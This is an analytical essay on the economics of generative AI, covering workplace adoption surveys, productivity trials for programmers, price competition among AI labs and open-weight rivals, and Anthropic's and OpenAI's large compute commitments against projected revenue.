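In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and for most tasks, fewer than half of the people doing them used AI.

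The labs' usage reports classify conversations by task, but the results depend on a guess about each user's occupation. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, a task that is part of the job for only 2.4% of workers. Users in other occupations were probably writing documents such as legal briefs or sales reports. When Bick and colleagues compared data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

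Usage reports are more helpful for comparing how intensively firms use AI. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) reported that the top 10% of firms by usage generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms, and that the gap was widening. Needlessly long code written by AI agents would also raise a firm's output on this measure.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, twice the share Gallup found in mid-2025. But in an early 2026 Gallup survey, covered by Stockton for Tom's Hardware, only 21% of respondents said AI was transforming how work gets done at their workplace.

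Businesses use much less AI on weekends than on weekdays, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026). Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. If use were even across the week, it would be 14%. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, weekend use would be almost as high as weekday use, so Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

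That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. An agent that answers customer complaints without supervision would also be busiest on weekdays, because that is when customers complain. The Sunday share could also have fallen because programmers who work weekends now make up a smaller part of the total.

### The personal computer and the internet

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. When use at home is included, it spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet. VentureBeat reported that generative AI reached nearly 40% adoption in two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

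Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts AI use at work or at home at 62% in May 2026. The share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would pass 50% in early 2027. But one survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found that use at work had recently fallen.

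The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is, because most people can try a chatbot for free, while a business in 1982 had to spend a substantial sum on a personal computer before anyone could try it. The economists attribute AI's faster spread at home partly to cost.

Personal computers reached the market around 1980, but their economic gains didn't show up in productivity data until the late 1990s, Fortune (2026) notes. If AI follows the same delay, ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 would lead to a productivity boom in the late 2030s.

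### Measuring the gains for programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even after finishing they thought it had saved 20%. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

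METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

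Both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR believes the true savings are larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to half an hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 4.5 hours out of 20, or 22.5%. If the programmer leaves those three tasks out of the trial because doing them by hand would be miserable, the trial will show no savings.

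Timing also became unreliable because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of the size of the gains and is redesigning the study. The trial began before the coding agents that drove the labs' growth in 2026, so it can't show what businesses gain from them now.

### Jobs, pay and revenue

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, then linked the answers to government data on earnings and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. In the government data, however, the economists found no effect on pay or hours worked, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

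The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, and the study doesn't show whether the saved time produced anything valuable. Pay and hours didn't change, but workers may have done more work for the same salary, in which case their employers gained.

Later American data also show few job losses. In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI hadn't changed their number of employees in the past six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) combined Ramp's spending data with employment records for more than 21,000 firms and found that those adopting AI increased their staff by 10%.

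Businesses that spend heavily on AI have grown faster. In Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), the quarter of firms that spent the most on AI had more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT appeared, while firms that spent nothing had increased theirs by 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before then, which makes the comparison more convincing. But companies that start to grow for other reasons also have more money for new software and more uses for it, so it is unclear how much of the difference AI caused.

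### From hours saved to national productivity

American workers reported in the second quarter of 2026 that generative AI saved 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.4% at the end of 2024, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. They used AI for 6.3% of working hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Without AI, that work would have taken 8.5% of working hours, so AI cut the time needed by about a quarter. The overall saving is small mainly because people use AI for so little of the week. At the same rate, saving 10% of all hours would require using AI for almost 30% of them.

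American employers pay roughly $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, so saving 2.2% of working time would be worth about $330 billion a year. That is well above the labs' combined worldwide revenue run rate of about $131 billion in October. It also implies a cost saving of about 1.2% for the economy, already more than Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years. But the actual gain may be smaller, because METR's programmers thought they were saving time when they were losing it, and some workers may use the saved time to finish work earlier instead of producing more.

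Executives report less of an effect than workers do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The two accounts may be compatible, since few managers would notice a 2% change spread over several years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is almost exactly the rate at which workers' reported savings have been growing.

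An extra half percentage point of annual productivity growth would be hard to see in the official statistics, because the growth rate varies by more than that from year to year. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but Kansas City Fed research cited by Fortune found that the improvement was "not yet broad-based" and that a few industries were responsible for most of it.

Limited evidence suggests that AI is contributing to productivity growth. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, in both the United States and Europe, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Gap*. They don't claim that AI caused the growth, and the industries that use it most, such as technology and finance, differ from others in many ways. The hidden investment behind the J-curve could also be holding measured productivity down for now.

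### The models or the firms

Patel argued in February that businesses would use more AI if it could do the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow organizations. Bick and colleagues found that people doing very similar work differ widely in their use of AI. If the models were the only limit, most people doing the same task would make the same choice. Clerical workers use AI less than its abilities would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Workers with more autonomy use it more.

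They also found that experienced users apply AI to a wider range of tasks, which suggests that people have to learn how to use it and then find more uses for it. Both findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

But these surveys count any help from AI, even a rewritten email, and the labs earn most of their money when customers hand over whole tasks. Until recently, AI could seldom complete whole tasks outside coding. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

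Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result takes $60 of the client's time. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. This costs an average of $665 if AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly, and $432 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. The break-even success rate is about 13%, which the best models passed at some point during the year. Many businesses that ignored AI agents in 2025 were therefore right to do so, and their caution is weak evidence of how quickly they will adopt agents that work.

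Epoch AI got a less encouraging result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

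The models reused existing ideas, didn't improve on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so a business can't rely on a model to check the result. Work that averages 82% may still save an employee a lot of time, but someone has to find and fix the errors.

The results of the two tests are reasonably consistent. A freelance client usually supplies a brief and wants a finished file, while an employee has to know what the organization cares about. Epoch AI is also a small research group with demanding standards, and many office jobs require less judgment. The models still seem to be the main limit on AI use for work like Epoch AI's, but firms and their staff are the main limit for routine writing and analysis, where many people already use AI and colleagues in the same job don't.

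### What would support each view

The main views predict different changes in these figures over the next year or two.

| Measure | Latest figure | If revenue follows capability | If adoption takes a decade or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly AI spending per employee at the median paying firm | $16 | Multiplies each year as typical firms copy heavy users | Rises slowly while a few firms spend far more |
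| Departments other than engineering | 28% of classified spending | Spend much more within months of models becoming able to do their work | Spend little more even as test scores rise |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | Rises faster each year | Keeps rising by about half a point a year |

The evidence so far is mixed. The rapid growth in customer support favors Amodei's view, while the slow growth in hours saved favors Narayanan and Kapoor's. Growth in the median firm's spending falls somewhere between the two views. Spending rose 6% in October. At that pace, it would double each year and reach $801, the amount the top 10% spend now, in about five and a half years.

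Between late September and late October, token use by a sample of Ramp's customers rose 37%, but their spending on tokens rose only 9%. This is roughly what people who think the labs are overspending would expect from businesses.

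## Whether labs can keep their customers and prices

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by about 20% between late September and late October. When prices fall that fast, customers can use far more AI without adding much to the labs' revenue.

In the extreme case, models become near substitutes, and labs undercut each other until prices are barely above the cost of inference. Anthropic spends about $15 of every $100 of revenue on compute to serve customers. If competition pushed its prices down to that cost, its October revenue run rate of $81 billion would shrink to about $12 billion for the same amount of work. Customers would keep the other $69 billion, and Anthropic would have nothing left for research, salaries or its other compute.

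A lab can keep charging well above cost if at least one of these is true:

- Its models do valuable work that no rival's model can do.
- Customers would lose time or money by switching.
- Compute is so scarce that rivals couldn't serve its customers even at a lower price.
- It sells products built around its models, such as Claude Code, that are harder to copy than the models themselves.

### A few suppliers or a commodity

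Amodei thinks AI will resemble cloud computing, which has three or four large suppliers. He told Patel in February that a newcomer would have to risk perhaps $100 billion and match the incumbents' skills, and that its entry would then lower profits. Cloud companies make money even though their services are similar, and Amodei expects AI models to differ more. Claude and GPT, for example, are good at different kinds of coding.

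He used the Cournot model, in which a few companies each decide how much to supply and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Suppose serving a request costs $20, nobody would pay more than $100, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. With n identical suppliers, the price is (100 + 20n) ÷ (n + 1).

| Suppliers | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 67% |
| 3 | $40 | 50% |
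| 4 | $36 | 44% |
| 10 | $27 | 27% |
| 50 | $22 | 7% |

The model assumes that companies fix their supply in advance. This is realistic while compute is scarce, because labs book capacity a year or more ahead. But if two labs had identical models and plenty of spare compute, each could win all of the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price would fall to $20.

Patel objected that a lab's margin depends on how good the next-best option is, so labs would have to keep improving their models forever to stay profitable. Amodei disagreed, but he acknowledged that he could be wrong if AI could build AI models by itself, because that ability might spread to everyone. But he thought the same thing would then happen to every other industry.

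Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more immediate problem for his comparison. A company can serve one without spending $100 billion to develop it. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, American companies such as Fireworks already sell access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A task that Kimi K3 can do therefore has many potential suppliers, while the hardest tasks have three or four.

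In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes a split market, in which the cost of a task collapses once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that is right, the labs' profits depend on how much customers spend on work that only the newest models can do.

### How long a lead lasts

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and finding the first public closed model that did at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better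 open-weight model appears.

Most other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

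| Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Capabilities index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

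The private benchmarks are probably the best guide to how well models do customers' work, because developers can't train models specifically for them. A lab's practical lead over open-weight models may therefore be more than twice Raschka's figure. Its lead over other closed labs is usually shorter.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Raschka found that major open-weight models were 71 days behind at release in mid-2024, 130 days in early 2025 and 95 days in July 2026, with no clear trend. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but both trends are based on few models.

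The length of a lab's lead matters because the lab can charge a premium only until a rival matches its model. Suppose, with invented figures, that each model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above the cost of serving it until a rival matches it, when the price falls to the cost of serving. The lab would need a three-month lead to recover what it spent on development.

| Lead | New models a year | Months at a premium | Premium earned | Cost of development | Left over |
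|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | $3 billion | $3 billion | nothing |
| 3 months | 4 | 12 | $12 billion | $12 billion | nothing |
| 12 months | 1 | 12 | $12 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

A lab with a three-month lead must release a new model every quarter to stay ahead all year, and each model has only three months to earn back its cost. With a twelve-month lead, it needs only one model a year. If customers are slow to leave, the effect is the same as a longer lead. If they took three months to switch after a rival caught up, the single model in the first row would earn $6 billion, for a profit of $3 billion. The lab in the second row could still charge a premium all year with two new models instead of four, for a profit of $6 billion.

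### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year, and that the annual drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the benchmark. According to Mozilla, by September 1, 2026, the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5, which was released in June, and cost 30% as much.

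Prices for the labs' own models have fallen unevenly. The dates and prices in the table come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), and the later Anthropic prices come from Sacra.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written, June–July 2026 | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 (July 30) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, then Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 |
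| Claude Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% about a month after announcing the model. Woolf notes that, by OpenAI's own comparison, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. OpenAI now needs to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's introductory price, but Sonnet 5.5 still costs the same as that introductory price.

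At the top of the range, prices have held up better. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in June, cost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50, twice as much as Opus 5 did. There is competition here too, though. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

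The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 but 40% less per task, so it must use about a quarter fewer tokens per task. New models can also make the average task more expensive, because customers give them harder work that takes more tokens. Toby Ord thinks these costs will persist, while Epoch AI has replied that the cost of any given ability soon drops.

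Total spending per customer has risen despite the price cuts. Anthropic's existing customers pay about nine times as much as they did a year ago. In the third quarter, discounts and cheaper new models reduced its revenue by $600 million, only about 3% of what it would have earned at the old prices. The $600 million probably excludes revenue lost when customers switched to a cheaper Claude model, which may be one reason Ramp's data shows a much steeper fall. The Anthropic and Ramp figures also cover periods that barely overlap.

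Corporate customers are concerned about the cost of AI. In June, Altman called this concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that by August, Chinese labs were winning business customers in the United States and Europe. A customer that spends millions of dollars on AI has good reason to look for a cheaper model, while one with a small budget may not bother.

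### How easily customers can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future service, according to Sacra, or about two months of sales at October's pace. Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, Kahn reported. But its contracted revenue grew 28% in the third quarter while its sales grew 47%, so contracts covered a shrinking share of its business.

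The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Their share was lower in the third quarter, at 21%, but customers of that size can still demand discounts.

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% combines the loss of customers who left with increased spending by those who stayed, so it can't be used to work out how many left. The figure would be the same if half of its customers had left and the other half had spent 18 times as much as before.

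Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring, but this is also weak evidence that customers switch between labs. OpenAI's run rate still rose by about $4 billion in the first quarter, while Anthropic's rose by about $21 billion. Anthropic mostly won new spending on coding agents rather than taking existing business from OpenAI. OpenAI's large customer base gave it little advantage in selling a new kind of product, and Anthropic could have the same problem when the next one appears.

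The third quarter is a better test, because OpenAI's models had improved while users disliked several of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how Anthropic retains Fable users' data. Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined run rate still fell only from 62% in the summer to 59% at the end of September. In October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) described OpenAI as gaining ground, but Anthropic's share returned to 62% that month if OpenAI's revenue was flat. Customers shift work between the labs with each release, as Sacra also reports, but so far the net effect has been small compared with the growth of the market.

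Some developers can switch models by changing a setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many labs' models, ranks models by the number of tokens they process. Luna ranked third in mid-August, less than three weeks after its price cut, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The ranking overstates Luna's commercial importance, because Opus 5 cost more than 20 times as much per token.

Products built around a model can make it harder for customers to switch labs. An employee who has connected Claude to company files and saved instructions for recurring tasks would have to set all of that up again elsewhere. Closed labs may also be able to train their models on feedback from these products' users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as a possible lasting advantage.

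But a lab that sells such products may compete with its own customers. Sacra, citing *Forbes*, says that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which lets it keep its customers while relying less on Claude.

### Rivals with other income

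Google and Meta can sell AI at a loss for years because advertising revenue covers the losses. This can be worthwhile if cheap AI keeps people using Google's search engine or Meta's apps. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to cover their losses. In July, クラウド Watch's *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026) listed Meta and SpaceXAI alongside OpenAI as companies competing on token prices.

Google is probably the more dangerous rival. It designs its own chips and can build Gemini into Search, Android and its office software, where many customers would get it without choosing a new supplier. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. But a price war that ruined Anthropic would be expensive for Google, because Google owns part of Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud platform, and expects Anthropic to pay it at least $121.3 billion for computing.

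Amazon is in a similar position. It invests in Anthropic and resells Claude, but on December 1 it also released an open-weight model, Ergo, which was about six months behind the best closed models. Because Amazon rents out computers, it can still profit from a free model as long as customers pay to run it.

### Signs of lasting pricing power

The best evidence that a lab can keep its customers and prices would be that it kept both after a rival offered an equally good model for less. To check this, outsiders would need to know how much customers spend on each model before and after a rival catches up. If customers keep spending on the first lab's model for a year after that, rather than three months, switching must be harder than the contracts suggest.

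Labs would also have to keep their high gross margins once compute is plentiful. Anthropic rented expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests it had more demand than it could serve. A company short of capacity has little reason to cut prices, so Anthropic's current margin may partly reflect a shortage that new data centers will end.

If businesses started signing multi-year contracts without large discounts, and contracted revenue grew faster than sales, that would suggest they don't expect a better or cheaper option soon. In June, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would have to stop subsidizing its customers once it had public shareholders to satisfy. If Anthropic raises prices in 2027 and customers don't use less Claude, it has pricing power that its 2026 price cuts did not show.

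## What happens when labs buy too much or too little compute

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. With each order, it has to guess how much customers will be spending a year or more later. If they spend less than expected, Anthropic pays for computers it doesn't need. If they spend more, it has to turn some customers away or rent extra capacity at a high price.

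### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

In February 2026, Amodei explained to Patel how he thinks about this bet. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that much demand, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion.

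If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027. If the second year of tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. In both cases Anthropic would owe $1 trillion a year and go bankrupt. Amodei thought it would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. That seems too pessimistic, since investors would probably lend $200 billion to a company growing almost ninefold a year, but nobody would cover the other two shortfalls.

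A year's delay is so dangerous because the expected growth is so fast. If a company orders compute for 20% growth and doesn't grow, its revenue is 17% lower than planned, but if it ordered for tenfold growth, its revenue is 90% lower.

Ordering too little compute is also risky. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that a shortage could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means he expects slower growth only about one time in ten. In February he described unnamed rivals as much less careful. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasted Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centers with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

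Anthropic grew close to tenfold in 2026 and had ordered too little compute for that growth. It rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

### How much to order

A lab buying compute has the same problem as a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *u* be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and *o* the loss on each unit left over. One more unit is worth ordering as long as the expected profit from selling it is greater than the expected loss from not selling it. The two are equal at the best order size, where the probability of having enough to meet demand is *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*).

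Suppose a lab will need between 4 and 14 gigawatts of capacity to serve its customers next year, and every amount in that range is equally likely. A gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, so *o* is $10 billion. A lab with thin margins takes in $12.5 billion from each gigawatt it uses, so *u* is $2.5 billion. A lab with high margins takes in $30 billion, so *u* is $20 billion.

| Lab | *u* | *o* | Best chance of meeting all demand | Best order |
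|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | 20% | 6 gigawatts |
| High margins | $20 billion | $10 billion | 67% | 10.7 gigawatts |
| High margins, but could go bankrupt | $20 billion | $60 billion | 25% | 6.5 gigawatts |
| High margins, could go bankrupt, and customers it turns away don't return | $60 billion | $60 billion | 50% | 9 gigawatts |

The third row adds $50 billion to *o*, assuming that each unused gigawatt raises the chance of bankruptcy by five percentage points and that bankruptcy would cost the owners $1 trillion. The fourth row adds $40 billion to *u* for the later profit a lab forgoes when it loses a gigawatt's worth of customers. Google could write off a few unused gigawatts and stay in business, so it should order more than an independent lab with the same forecast and margins.

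Amodei probably meant by the 10th-percentile rule that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills in that scenario. Ordering only enough compute for that scenario would be more cautious than any of these rows, and would be best if an unused gigawatt cost nine times as much as a missing one. Amodei called good margins "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little." In the example, the 10th percentile is 5 gigawatts, which would bring the high-margin lab $150 billion, enough to pay for 15 gigawatts before research and salaries.

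Mistakes also cost less than the table shows, because a lab that is short of compute can sometimes rent more. If a missing gigawatt costs $15 billion at short notice instead of $10 billion, the high-margin lab loses only $5 billion per missing gigawatt, and its best order falls from 10.7 to 7.3 gigawatts. But short-term rental is least reliable when every lab is short at once.

A lab that has ordered too much compute can give the excess to its researchers. Amodei described a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half for research. Leaving out other costs, the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want only $90 billion of service, it loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute for research. If they want $210 billion, it makes a $110 billion profit but has only $30 billion of compute for research.

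Profit in this model depends heavily on forecasting errors. Patel asked whether Anthropic's forecast of a profit in 2028 meant it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no, because the lab in his example would make money even if it predicted demand exactly. He also argued that extra research compute brings diminishing returns, so a lab wouldn't want to spend everything on it. A lab that has ordered too much compute can therefore get some value from the excess, but probably less than it paid.

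### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute. Earlier reports gave much lower totals.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | at least $518 billion | Deals with six partners, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's chips in 2028–2031 |
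| October 26 | up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| October 28 | roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz's reading of the public prospectus |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The September figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. The two October 26 totals come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and from Kahn.

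Most of the differences come from what each total includes. The October prospectus left the overall figure blank, so reporters had to add up overlapping parts themselves. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and that it later added about $245 billion. These add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure, but the sum is only approximate because the parts overlap.

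Some of the increase is new spending. Between the September draft and the November 2 filing, the minimum owed to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the minimum owed to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

The table lists the main contracts. Their dates and cancellation terms come from the September draft, so Anthropic may have changed some of them since.

| Partner | Amount | Terms |
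|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | To July 2033; Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | To April 2036; similar terms |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | To May 2033; Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in September | Five-year equipment leases; neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
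| SpaceX, which now owns xAI | up to $120.5 billion, from $84.5 billion in September | To 2029; largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion in September | Cancellation terms not reported |

In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The SpaceX and AMD deals made up almost exactly the remaining fifth. The 80% figure doesn't necessarily apply to the $900.9 billion total. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that the three cloud companies' minimums total $276.2 billion. Adding the Broadcom leases brings firm commitments to at least $437 billion, just under half of the $900.9 billion. The true share is probably higher, because the total includes other leases and contracts that require payment regardless of use.

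Some of the power and data center contracts last 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Anthropic also bears the fuel costs of some planned gas plants, with no cap. It has more flexibility over chips, because in the data centers that other companies will run for it, Anthropic commits to the building first and to most of the chips later. Chips are most of a data center's cost, so Anthropic can delay most of the spending until it knows more about demand.

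Anthropic's bet has grown about as fast as its revenue. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion, or 12 times its run rate. By November they were 11 times its run rate. (Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, which can't be right if the total then was $105 billion.)

### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much it could cancel. Press figures for its planned compute spending range from $600 billion to $856 billion. The higher figure appears to come from a July 2026 presentation. Dina notes that the presentation also projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If the $856 billion covers the same years, OpenAI must expect to take in at least $578 billion, plus enough to cover its expenses other than compute.

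OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If both plans run to 2030, that leaves $550–806 billion for the four years after 2026, or about $138–202 billion a year. OpenAI's capacity forecast implies similar annual spending. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. At Amodei's price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost $120–180 billion a year.

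OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion of cash over 2026 and 2027, according to unnamed sources. If the July total still holds, it would burn another $193 billion over 2028–2030, or about $64 billion a year.

### Revenue against the bills

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, less than a year's revenue even at October's pace. It expects its commitments to cost $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion. Payments should therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, though they may vary from year to year. Almost all of the remaining $449 billion is due in 2031–2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

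The table compares the average annual bills with three revenue paths, starting from run rates of $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI.

| Average per year | Anthropic, October 2027 to end of 2030 | OpenAI, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute bill** | **$117 billion, already committed** | **$138–202 billion, planned** |
| Revenue if it doubles every year | $612 billion | $271 billion |
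| Revenue if it grows 20% a year | $133 billion | $74 billion |
| Revenue if it stays flat | $81 billion | $50 billion |

The two bills aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts, and OpenAI can drop any part of its plan that it hasn't signed for.

If Anthropic's revenue doubles every year, its main problem will be a shortage of compute. At the second quarter's ratio of about two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, $612 billion of revenue would require about $294 billion of compute a year, two and a half times what it has committed to. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more compute.

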